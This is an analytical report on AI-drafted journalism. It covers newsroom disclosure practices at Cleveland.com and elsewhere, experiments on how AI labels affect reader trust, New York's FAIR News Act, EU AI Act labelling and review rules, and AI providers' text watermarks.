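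Four current and former journalists at the paper criticised the policy to the Post anonymously, saying they feared retribution. One said that Quinn had encouraged "unfettered use" of ChatGPT in 2025 and that AI-written stories had few real safeguards. Quinn disputed this, saying that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. Another worried that the paper would become a "content farm" and that young reporters would lose their training. A staff member who had tried to use the tools was surprised to read in an annual review that they hadn't used AI enough.

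Quinn also told the Post that reporters in three suburban counties are expected to file four stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours per story for the reporting, the notes and the final review. Some of these stories only rewrite a press release, but the schedule still gives reporters a reason to skim. Atassi told CJR that reporters produce the same number of stories as before, which seems to conflict with the quota unless the two editors were describing different reporters.

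Kennedy, who teaches journalism, accepts the method for stories about a house fire or a court hearing but not for a story built from many interviews, because choosing what to include and emphasise is part of the reporter's work. A commenter on his blog adds that reporters often notice a gap in their reporting only when they try to write the story. An outline like Drown's may expose some of these gaps, but a chatbot can produce a smooth story that hides the rest.

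### The Express Desk byline

The Post describes a byline that pairs the reporter's name with "Advance Local Express Desk", which suggests speed but not the use of AI. A note at the bottom of each AI-drafted article says that it "was produced with assistance from AI tools" and that the site's staff reviewed it. "Assistance" understates the role of the AI tools, which wrote the draft.

CJR gives a different account of when the shared byline appears, reporting that the desk is credited only if the reporter did minimal work, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript. Otherwise only the reporter is named, even though a model wrote the draft. Quinn defended this by comparing AI to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers never disclosed using. But Excel doesn't write the words that readers see. Both accounts could be true if every AI-drafted story carried the note and only the byline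 varied, but CJR doesn't mention a note.

In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government for Cleveland.com, posted on X that the site had published an article under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She "did not write or review a word of it", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*. The article, about the departure of a county law director, came from the "Cleveland.com Express Desk". The site removed Durbin's name and added a correction, which did not mention AI, saying that a reporter's byline "was added to the story in error".

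Quinn blamed "a miscommunication between a couple of editors" and said the paper had fixed the byline as soon as it saw Durbin's post, according to *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026) on Dynamics of Writing, a blog about journalism teaching. That is plausible, and Durbin did not say that the article contained a factual error. But Quinn had told readers that reporters get the final say, and the paper gave Durbin no say before publishing this article under her name. A publishing system could prevent this by adding a reporter's name only after she approves the text. The blog argues that readers who used to trust Durbin's name now have to wonder whether she, or any person, wrote the story.

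In October 2026, unionised journalists at two other Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier in Kent and Ravenna, withheld their bylines to protest against an AI tool introduced by their owner, USA Today Co., according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). The protest may put pressure on the company, but it also leaves readers without the reporter's name.

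### Rules for staff in other newsrooms

Some newsrooms ban AI drafting. Kansas Reflector's *Our pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026) says that the site "has not and will not run stories or columns created by artificial intelligence". A ban like this is easy to understand and makes labels on individual articles unnecessary, provided that the staff obey it. Readers can't easily check whether they do, and in the newspaper audit, both papers with a ban had a flagged article.

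The Philadelphia Inquirer promises to tell readers if AI tools "meaningfully shape reporting or storytelling", and to explain how. An editor has to decide what counts as meaningful, and Quinn could argue that a draft built from Drown's notes and outline doesn't qualify. Most policies are vaguer. In a 2023 study of 52 international news organisations with AI guidelines, 90% required some disclosure, but 82% did not spell out how or under what circumstances.

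The Baltimore Sun replaced the byline on two news analyses with a note saying that they were the work of an AI tool and that staff had reviewed them. One of the analyses twice called Donald Trump the "former president", according to Kennedy. The Sun had disclosed how it produced the text, but readers still got an error that a reviewer should have caught.

Newsrooms that allow AI drafting without a label tell readers the least. By CJR's account, Cleveland.com is one of them, at least for stories with substantial reporting. Poynter reports that it has also published AI-generated videos without disclosure, including one with animated versions of Quinn and a colleague. The best argument for omitting the label is that the reporter takes full responsibility for the story either way, but this holds only if she has actually reviewed it, as Durbin's case shows.

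### What a label does to trust and belief

Researchers have tested labels by showing people the same text with and without one. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans online and showed each person one of three AI-generated articles, attributed to an invented outlet called "Intelligent Press". The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some readers, chosen at random, also saw a label disclosing the use of AI, a list of the article's sources, or both.

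Readers who saw the AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 for readers who didn't. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is small next to the variation between readers (standard deviation about 2.3). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader from the labelled group would give a lower rating than one from the unlabelled group about 55% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the label had no effect.

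The label made readers trust the outlet less, but it didn't change how accurate or fair they found the article. Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work, who are probably also the most likely to pay for a newspaper. However, Toff and Simon took the label's wording from the website of the company that supplied the articles, which advertises "fully autonomous" news. A label describing Newman's desk might reduce trust less.

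Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first experiment, each participant saw 16 headlines and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. A label reading "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings whether a headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. When no headline had a label, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

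Their second experiment explains much of this. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no significant effect on belief if they read that AI had only improved the style or had written a first draft. It reduced belief only if they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no definition. People who see a bare label evidently assume that no human was involved. On this evidence, Cleveland.com could replace "assistance from AI tools" with a plain statement that AI wrote the first draft and a reporter checked it, with little loss of belief in the story.

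Labels also don't seem to help readers tell true from false. In two experiments from 2022 with 4,034 Americans, Pennycook and his co-authors found that people were more likely to reject headlines attributed to AI, whether the headlines were true or false.

Even this discount may disappear when a text makes an argument. Gallegos and colleagues showed more than 1,500 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, labelled as the work of AI or of a human expert. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no difference, even though most participants believed them (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*). This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because readers can judge an argument without trusting the person who made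 it, but have to take a reporter's word for what happened at a council meeting. A label on an opinion piece, like the one on Hausmann's column, may therefore inform readers without making them harder to persuade.

### Longer labels and lists of sources

Many guidelines recommend detailed disclosures that describe the AI's tasks, the human review and a way to report errors. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared these with one-line labels in a laboratory in the Netherlands. Every participant first read four articles without a label. Some then read eight more with one-line labels, and the rest read eight with detailed ones. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and after each set of four they said whether they would subscribe to the (fictional) outlet.

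| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The apparently large fall in subscriptions comes from an analysis of only 34 people. The overall difference between no label and a detailed one narrowly missed statistical significance, and only the detailed label on heavily AI-written articles showed a significant difference. Participants also always saw the unlabelled articles first, so boredom or practice with the tokens could explain some of the change.

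The comparison between the two kinds of label avoids the problem of order, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version said that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed version listed content structuring, language refinement and fact-check suggestions. Readers of the detailed version learned about more AI use, so they may have been reacting to that instead.

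The researchers excluded six other participants who hadn't noticed or read the label in at least one session, despite being told to read it. Ordinary readers get no such instruction and would presumably miss more labels, especially ones at the bottom of the page, like Cleveland.com's.

A list of sources looks more promising. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the AI label reduced trust mainly when the article had no such list. The list did not significantly raise trust by itself, so it seems to have reassured people specifically about AI. A local newspaper could similarly link to the meeting transcript or name the people its reporter interviewed, which would also help readers check quotations.

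*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) describes several designs suggested by participants in the Dutch study, including an icon that opens a fuller explanation, a bar showing the proportion of AI work and a "no AI used" label. Nobody in that study tested whether these designs keep readers' trust. The icon seems the most practical, since it gives details to readers who want them without putting a paragraph above every story. A percentage bar would be harder to get right. If a model writes every sentence from a reporter's notes, the AI share could be 100% when measured by wording but almost zero when measured by reporting.

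### What readers say and what they do

In surveys, readers are wary of AI-written news and strongly favour disclosure. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 41% of American adults thought AI would write a news story worse than a journalist would, and 19% thought it would do better. A Reuters Institute survey in six countries that year found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants said outlets should tell readers when they use AI. Of these, most wanted a note explaining how AI was used, and half favoured a byline crediting the AI.

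People don't always act on their answers to general questions like these. In the Dutch study, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label, yet that label was associated with fewer subscriptions. Half of the 34 said they would think better of an outlet for disclosing AI use. At Cleveland.com, stories that AI writes from the staff's podcasts drew more than 10 million page views in a year, according to Quinn. Those page views reflect what readers did, but they don't show that readers approve of AI writing, because many may have clicked and left without seeing any note.

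Participants in the experiments face no consequences for rating an invented outlet or saying they would subscribe to it, so tests on real news sites are better evidence. Trusting News' *New research* describes a project with 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The project combined a survey with two A/B tests, which show different readers different versions of the same page. In the survey, most people trusted a particular story less after seeing a disclosure. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* says that the A/B tests gave a "slightly more nuanced picture". It also reports that the use of AI seemed to matter more to people than any explanation, which is less encouraging than Altay and Gilardi's result with definitions.

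### The advantage of staying silent

Disclosure therefore puts an honest outlet at a disadvantage. Suppose two papers use the same software to draft the same council story, and only one adds a label. If Toff and Simon's result carries over, readers will trust the honest paper slightly less than the other, whose use of the software they don't know about, even though both stories are equally accurate.

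Silence has its own risk, because someone may find out. An editor who cared only about trust would compare the cost of the label with

expected cost of silence = chance of discovery × trust lost if discovered

Assuming a label lowers an outlet's rating by 0.4 points on the 10-point scale, a 25% chance of discovery makes silence the worse choice whenever exposure would lower the rating by more than 1.6 points. If the chance is only 5%, exposure would have to lower it by more than 8 points, but the outlet had only 5.9 to begin with. So, apart from honesty, a newspaper that expects not to be caught has little reason to disclose.

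The risk of exposure grows with the number of articles. A reporter filing four stories a day produces about 1,000 a year. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the paper's hidden AI use, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 63%. A paper that uses AI for an occasional press release could go undetected for years, while a desk like Newman's would probably be found out quickly. Free detectors raise the risk for both, since any reader can paste in a suspicious article, as readers did with Alpert's essay.

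It is harder to say how much trust an outlet loses when readers discover that it hid its use of AI. Trusting News warns that hiding it "could damage trust even more than being transparent", but presents this as a possibility, not a measured effect. The experiments described above don't answer the question because the readers who saw unlabelled text hadn't discovered any concealment. A direct test would give one group a labelled article. A second group would read the same article without a label, then a report from a rival paper that AI had written it. Both groups would then rate the outlet. The real scandals are poor evidence because most also involved invented quotations or people, which would have damaged trust even if a human had made them up.

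### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels on some stories may also mislead readers about the rest. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier fact-checking research on the "implied truth" effect, in which labelling some false stories as false made unlabelled false stories more believable. AI labels could have a similar effect. A Cleveland.com reader who has seen the Express Desk byline a few times might reasonably assume that a story under Drown's name alone is in her own words. That assumption could be wrong if CJR's account of the byline rule is accurate.

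How much a missing label should tell a reader depends on how many AI articles have one:

share of unlabelled articles that are AI-written = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In the newspaper audit, about 9.1% of all articles were wholly or partly AI-written, and about 3.5% of those carried a label. At those rates, 8.8% of unlabelled articles would contain AI text, so readers could infer almost nothing from a missing label. The 8.8% would fall to 4.8% if outlets labelled half of their AI articles, and to 1% if they labelled 90%.

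The danger is greatest in the middle of this range, when labels are common enough for readers to rely on them but many outlets still leave them off. An outlet that hides its AI use would then avoid the penalty for a label and also get credit for human writing it didn't do. A "no AI used" label wouldn't solve this by itself, because a dishonest outlet could print one too. Requiring every newspaper to label its AI use would remove the advantage of hiding it, but only if someone could tell which papers were breaking the rule.

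## Two attempts to require labels by law, in New York and the European Union

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require news outlets to label articles written largely by AI. A similar duty has applied in the European Union since 2 August 2026, under Article 50(4) of its AI Act. Both have a large exemption. New York's covers anything eligible for copyright, while the EU's covers text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

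### The FAIR News Act

New York's FAIR News Act is S8451-B in the Senate and A8962-B in the Assembly. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would require a label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The label would be a conspicuous statement at the top of the page, or a spoken one at the start of audio, disclosing that AI was used this way. Content eligible for copyright registration would be exempt.

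The bill covers publications and programmes in any medium that provide news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment and are accessible in New York. That includes nearly every news website in the world.

The New York bill requires the content to carry a label but doesn't specify who must add it. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* objects that a station could be liable for a national or international report without knowing that a model had written it. A newspaper would run the same risk by reprinting press releases, many of which now contain AI text. But an exemption for outside material would also have excused the Chicago Sun-Times for printing a reading list that nobody in its newsroom had looked at.

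Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. The office could issue subpoenas and ask a court for an injunction without proving that anyone had been harmed. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The bill leaves open whether each article counts as a separate offence. If it does, an outlet with 1,000 unlabelled articles could owe $4,996,000.

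### What the legislature dropped

The original bill of July 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, was much broader. It would have required news employers to:

- tell their workers when and how they used generative AI to create content;
- have a person with the power to approve, reject or change AI-generated content review it before publication;
- obtain workers' consent, and give them a chance to bargain over payment, before allowing anyone to train a generative model on their work;
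- protect confidential sources and material that AI systems could reach.

It would also have banned uses of AI that led to layoffs, shortened hours or moved existing duties away from staff. Legislators removed all of this and kept the label, with its copyright exemption. BillTrack50's *NY S08451* dates the final text to 1 June 2026 and its passage to 5 June, so publishers and unions had only a few days to respond to the exact wording.

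Removing the review requirement is the change that matters most for accuracy. Under the original bill, a person had to review an AI-generated article and the outlet had to label it, unless the copyright exemption applied. Under the final version, an outlet could publish an AI-generated article that nobody had read, as long as it labeled the article. For example, the Alder Falls paper could print its invented library patron and still comply by including the label.

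The consent rule would have required a newspaper to get its reporters' agreement before licensing their work to an AI company as training data, and would have barred it from punishing those who refused. The final bill has no rule on training.

The legislature kept its opening findings, which declare a strong government interest in "the preservation of human news work". No remaining provision protects journalists' jobs, except perhaps by making AI articles less attractive to publish. This mismatch could make the law harder to defend in court, where the state would have to show that the label serves its stated purpose.

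### Votes and supporters

The Senate approved the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, argued that it would protect public trust in reporting. She told colleagues that soon after she introduced it, a website posted an apparently AI-generated article claiming the bill had already passed. The website listed no directors. A label would have helped the article's readers, but anonymous websites are among the least likely to add one, and the attorney general would first have to find out who ran the site.

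Several unions supported the bill. Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) points out that New York has no law on AI in journalism. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, argues that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. He expects the law to hold newsrooms to those guidelines, according to Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026).

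He is right that a guideline alone guarantees little, as the quotation scandals showed. But the final bill would enforce only its own labeling requirement, not a newsroom's other promises. Edwards says he and Orland wrote the Ars Technica article themselves, so the bill probably would not have applied to it, even though its quotations came from ChatGPT.

### The First Amendment objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, argues that courts would apply strict scrutiny to the bill, which would require the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. Calvert also cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida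 law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them.

A one-line statement about how a newspaper wrote its own article is factual, and it is a small intrusion compared with printing an opponent's reply. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that requiring the statement would make newsrooms take a position in a public controversy, because they would have to disclose their use of AI but of no other technology. He also distinguishes this requirement from New York's rule on AI-generated performers in advertisements, since commercial speech gets less protection than editorial content.

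The label experiments partly support his argument, because AI labels made people doubt even true headlines. A publisher could use that result to argue that the state was making it discredit accurate reporting. The state could reply that readers are entitled to decide for themselves how much a model's role matters.

Opponents have a stronger argument about investigations. To learn whether a model had substantially written a story, the attorney general would probably need the newsroom's drafts and chatbot logs, which may include unpublished notes or the names of sources. New York's shield law, which limits when officials can force journalists to reveal sources, might protect some of this material. The original bill would have added an AI safeguard to that law, but legislators removed that provision. The free-expression group FIRE warns that the threat of enforcement could discourage critical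 coverage of the officials who enforce the law. This concern is plausible because New York's attorney general is an elected politician whom the state's newspapers have to cover.

Rottman also fears that a court could use an injunction to halt publication. The bill allows orders against a "violation", so an outlet could presumably comply by adding the label and leaving the article online. But an editor who believed a reporter had written the article would still face a hard choice, because complying would mean publishing a label the editor considered false.

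The bill also doesn't define "substantially". Fahy said during the debate that spell check would not count. Using a model to draft the whole library story clearly would. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asks whether grammar polishing and research would count. Calvert adds that courts can strike down a law on speech if its terms are too vague for people to know when it applies.

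### The copyright exemption

The bill's copyright exemption could cover most articles. American copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect text generated entirely by AI. But, as Calvert explains, the US Copyright Office holds that a copyrightable work can still be protected as a whole if a person used AI as an assistive tool or included AI-generated material in it.

Suppose a model writes a 500-word story about the library vote and Dana Ruiz corrects one misspelling. Because she added almost nothing, the story would probably be ineligible for copyright and need a label. If she instead writes a new opening, rearranges the arguments and adds 100 words of her own, the article as a whole may be eligible for copyright. On a broad reading of the exemption, it would then not need a label, even though a model wrote most of the words.

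The broadcasters' association expects the law to have minimal practical effect because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright. But R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) predicts a heavy burden, especially for small outlets. R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that small outlets would have to answer an unsettled, case-by-case copyright question for every article and might label everything or stop using AI.

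Both predictions could be partly right. The exemption may cover most articles, but an outlet would still have to prove that it applied if the attorney general asked. A large publisher can pay a lawyer to do that, while a three-person newsroom might add a label it didn't need. If many outlets did this, the label would become less useful, because readers could no longer use it to tell a fully machine-written article from one that a reporter had rewritten.

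Publishers have another reason to avoid the label. The bill requires it only on content that isn't eligible for copyright, so a company accused of copying a labeled article could cite the label as an admission that nobody owns the text. A publisher suing over the use of its articles as training data, as Advance is, would have good reason to argue that its AI-drafted stories had enough human authorship for copyright and so needed no label.

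### The bill's fate

The Post-Journal predicted in June that Governor Kathy Hochul would sign the bill, partly because she had approved the law on AI performers in advertisements. The bill was still awaiting her decision on 1 October, according to R Street. On 4 November it was one of 388 bills she had yet to decide on, according to the civic group NYPIRG, which urged her to approve it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). Its status since then is unclear. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative gives 31 December as her deadline. If she signed on that day, the law would take effect on 1 March 2027.

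The bill's text might change even if Hochul signs it. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to pass later if the governor approves the bill now. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that Hochul did this with at least five of the 61 bills she had dealt with by 23 November. An amendment defining "substantially", for example, would answer one of the main objections.

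One of the bills Hochul vetoed that month is easy to confuse with the FAIR News Act, but it would have required operators of generative AI systems to warn users that the output might be inaccurate, and did not regulate newsrooms. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she called it "inflexible" and raised constitutional concerns, partly because it would have applied to artistic content that isn't meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of news media includes entertainment programming, so she could make a similar objection to it.

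### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's labelling duty falls on "deployers", the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. A newspaper is a deployer when it drafts a story with ChatGPT. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The disclosure must be clearly visible by the time readers first encounter the text. A note at the bottom of an article, like Cleveland.com's, would probably come too late.

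This rule doesn't include the word "substantially", so even a modest AI rewrite could count as manipulation. But it covers fewer subjects than the New York bill because it applies only to matters of public interest, a phrase the Act doesn't define. A council vote obviously qualifies, but a minor football match might not.

The rule may also let a newspaper publish AI-written material from outside without telling its readers. If a public relations firm writes a press release with AI and a newspaper reprints it unchanged, the firm seems to be the deployer, because the newspaper used no AI. By contrast, New York's bill could punish a newspaper for AI use it knew nothing about.

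An outlet needs no label if the AI text has both gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or company. Having someone read the articles is therefore not enough to exempt an anonymous website, and a famous newspaper that accepts responsibility for its AI text must still label it if nobody checked it.

### What counts as review

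The Act doesn't define human review or editorial control. Skimming the library story for style might count as review, or the editor might also have to compare it with the recording of the meeting, which is the only way she could discover that the patron was invented. The word "process" suggests that the Act requires more than clicking "publish", but the Act doesn't specify how much more.

"Editorial control" could be broader still. A newspaper might argue that it controls an automated weather page because its editors chose the data, wrote the model's instructions and check a few reports each week. But the exemption probably requires someone to control each particular text, since it refers to AI-generated content that has "undergone" the process. Otherwise an outlet could set up its software carefully once and then publish thousands of unlabeled articles that no editor had read.

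The European Media Freedom Act defines "editorial responsibility" roughly as effective control over the selection and organisation of what a media service publishes. An ordinary newspaper easily meets that definition, so for established outlets the exemption depends almost entirely on the review.

The EU's Code of Practice, completed in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's transparency rules. One half is for AI providers and covers machine-readable marks in their output. The other half is for deployers, including publishers, and lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. For example, a newspaper where a desk editor approves every story does not need a separate AI department to approve them too.

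The code's first draft, from December 2025, suggests what records could support a claim to the exemption. It called for the identity of whoever held editorial responsibility, an overview of the staff and procedures used for review, the date of approval and a reference to the approved version. For the library story, an entry might read "approved by the city editor, 3 March, version 4". This would show that someone approved the text and help trace a later change, but it wouldn't show whether the city editor had listened to the recording. A record that also listed the sources she checked would be much better evidence, though it would take longer to keep.

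Existing procedures also vary in quality. Mediahuis and Berlingske both published invented quotations even though they required human oversight at the time. If an authority accepted a written procedure as proof of review, both companies could have supplied one.

### Who enforces the EU rule

Market surveillance authorities designated by each member state enforce Article 50(4). They can demand documents, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €60,000.

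The European Commission's guidelines can help these authorities interpret the rule the same way, but they don't bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can make the final decision on what "human review" means. Until it does, an authority in one country could accept a quick read while another expects a check against sources.

New York's publishers worry about government officials judging the quality of editing, and a press regulator might too. The EU exemption reduces that risk for outlets that review their text, because they don't have to justify how much of it a model wrote. But to test whether a review was genuine, an authority would still have to look inside the newsroom.

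### Four articles under both laws

The two laws can treat the same article very differently. The New York results below assume that the bill becomes law unchanged.

| Article | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Weather report that nobody reviewed | Label | Label, if the weather counts as a matter of public interest |
| AI draft that a reporter checked and edited | Depends on how much she added | No label |
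| Machine translation that nobody reviewed | Unclear | Probably a label |
| Column that AI condensed and editors reviewed | Probably no label | No label |

Suppose a model turns forecast data into a 150-word weather report and a website posts it automatically. New York's law requires a label because text with no human author can't be copyrighted. The EU requires one only if the report concerns a matter of public interest, which a warning about a dangerous storm certainly does but a forecast of light cloud may not. If a staff member reads each report before publication, the EU no longer requires a label, but New York still does unless she also contributes enough wording to make the report copyrightable.

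At Cleveland.com, Hannah Drown supplies notes and an outline, a model drafts the story, and she checks the draft. If she checks it carefully, the EU exemption should apply no matter how little she changes. New York's exemption depends on how much of her own expression is in the finished article. Her outline and any sentences kept from her notes could count, but the facts she gathered could not, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

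This can produce odd results in New York. A reporter who spends an hour checking an AI draft against a recording and finds nothing wrong may have to label it, while one who rewrites half of the draft to make it livelier, without checking the quotations, may not. The EU rule makes more sense in the first case, because that reporter has done far more to protect readers. But it would be hard to apply to the second reporter, who worked on the text without verifying it.

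If a reporter writes a story in English and software translates it into Spanish, with no check by a Spanish speaker, every Spanish word comes from the software, but the selection of facts and the structure are the reporter's. Her original is eligible for copyright. It is less clear whether that makes the Spanish version eligible under the New York exemption, since a machine wrote everything new in it. R Street lists translation among the uses that would leave editors unsure.

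When software translates an English article into Spanish, it generates a new text, so under the EU law, editing the English original shouldn't count as reviewing the translation. A translation error could reverse the meaning of a quotation that was correct in English. If a bilingual editor checks the Spanish version, the outlet can leave off the label. Papers that use the software because they have no one who reads Spanish may find that check difficult to arrange.

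Ricardo Hausmann wrote a long draft and used AI to shorten it before sending it to the Financial Times. If much of his wording or structure survived, the column should be eligible for copyright, so New York would require no label. In the EU, the editors' review and the newspaper's responsibility for the column would probably exempt it too. The newspaper put a notice on the column under its own code, but probably neither law would have required one.

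It is harder to tell whether Stanley Druckenmiller's column in the Wall Street Journal would need a label. The Journal's editors presumably reviewed it, which would qualify it for the EU exemption. In New York, where the Journal has its headquarters, the requirement would depend on how much of the text Druckenmiller wrote or reworked, and the attorney general would need his drafts to find out.

### Does the EU exemption protect accountability?

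The best argument for the exemption is that it gives publishers a reason to check machine-written text. A publisher who fears that an AI label would make readers trust it less can lawfully avoid one by having someone review the text. If outlets obeyed the rule, readers would know that no one had checked a labeled article, which is more useful than knowing that a model had helped to write it.

But the exemption probably leaves most AI text from established newsrooms unlabelled, since their guidelines nearly always require human supervision. To take invented but plausible numbers, if an outlet publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a year and reviews 950 of them, it has to label at most 50.

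The exemption suits readers who care mainly about who takes responsibility for an article, but not the many who want newsrooms to disclose AI writing even after humans have verified the information.

A more practical weakness is that an outlet may wrongly believe it qualifies for the human-review exemption. Staff at Politiken, for example, didn't properly carry out the required human approval of its false fact box. A similar box on a matter of public interest would arguably need a label under Article 50(4), but the newspaper would learn this only after someone found the mistakes. A newsroom that accidentally skips the review will usually omit the label too, so the articles that most need a warning may not get one.

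The requirement of editorial responsibility adds little in such cases, because Politiken, Berlingske and Mediahuis were already answerable for what they published and readers could complain to them. The requirement does more against anonymous websites, which have to identify a responsible person or label their text, although an authority can enforce this only if it can find them.

The exemption would be stronger if outlets published the reviewer's name and what she checked, in a short line such as "The city editor compared this article with the meeting recording". Readers would then have someone to hold responsible, and falsely claiming a review would be riskier, because a misquoted councillor could ask the editor how she had missed the error. The outlet could also add that a model wrote the first draft.

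Even an honest review doesn't help companies keep machine-written text out of their training data, because the reviewer may have corrected every fact in an article and left the model's sentences in place. If a company removed every article with an EU label from the hypothetical outlet above, it would remove the 50 that nobody had reviewed and keep the other 950.

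## Watermarks and signed records for text

A newspaper in the EU can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has reviewed it, but the text may still contain a hidden mark. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. It makes no exception for text that an editor has checked. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the mark doesn't replace a publisher's own disclosure where the law requires one.

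Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) appeared on 14 August, twelve days after the rule took effect. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices and adds no hidden characters. Readers can't see it, but someone with the key, a secret value that controls the pattern, can test for it.

### What Anthropic marks and who can check

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the watermark, although it may be unreliable for six older ones under some developer settings. The company marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Text is marked in its own apps, its API (the interface other companies' software uses to access the model) and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The watermark doesn't identify the user or the conversation.

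Few people can check for it. In early December 2026 the detector was in a private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus some businesses with their own duties under the Act. An opinion editor with doubts about a guest column can ask for access, but ordinary readers can't paste in the column themselves the way they did with Pangram.

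According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's Code of Practice restricts less reliable detection tools, including those for watermarks in plain text, to specialists. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that providers must make detection available to people who may come across the content. A company that follows the Code is probably safe for now, since the Commission has judged the Code adequate.

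Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed a text watermark in 2022, said he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Restricting access to detection tools may prevent some false accusations and make the watermark harder to defeat, but it also leaves most readers relying on someone else to run the test.

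Under the Commission's guidelines, the law doesn't require a mark on spelling and grammar corrections, minor polishing, transcripts, translations or very short output such as image captions. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that goes beyond minor corrections and changes a text's style, structure and meaning. So the condensing that Ricardo Hausmann used for his Financial Times column would probably need one.

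Anthropic goes further than the guidelines on translation, because Claude chooses every word of the new text. If Dana Ruiz wrote the library story herself and had Claude translate it into Spanish, the Spanish version could test positive for a watermark.

### The December deadline and other developers

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July gave them the extra four months (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

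Some headlines about the December date overstated its effect. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce. Gábor (2026), in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, told Hungarian readers that AI trickery was over. The law has exemptions, and it also doesn't require providers to mark text generated before 2 August, so it doesn't cover any of the 2025 articles in the newspaper audit.

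OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to mark text. In August its efforts still centred on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). In October it announced a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but only in the EU. API customers can opt in, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is opening detection to researchers first.

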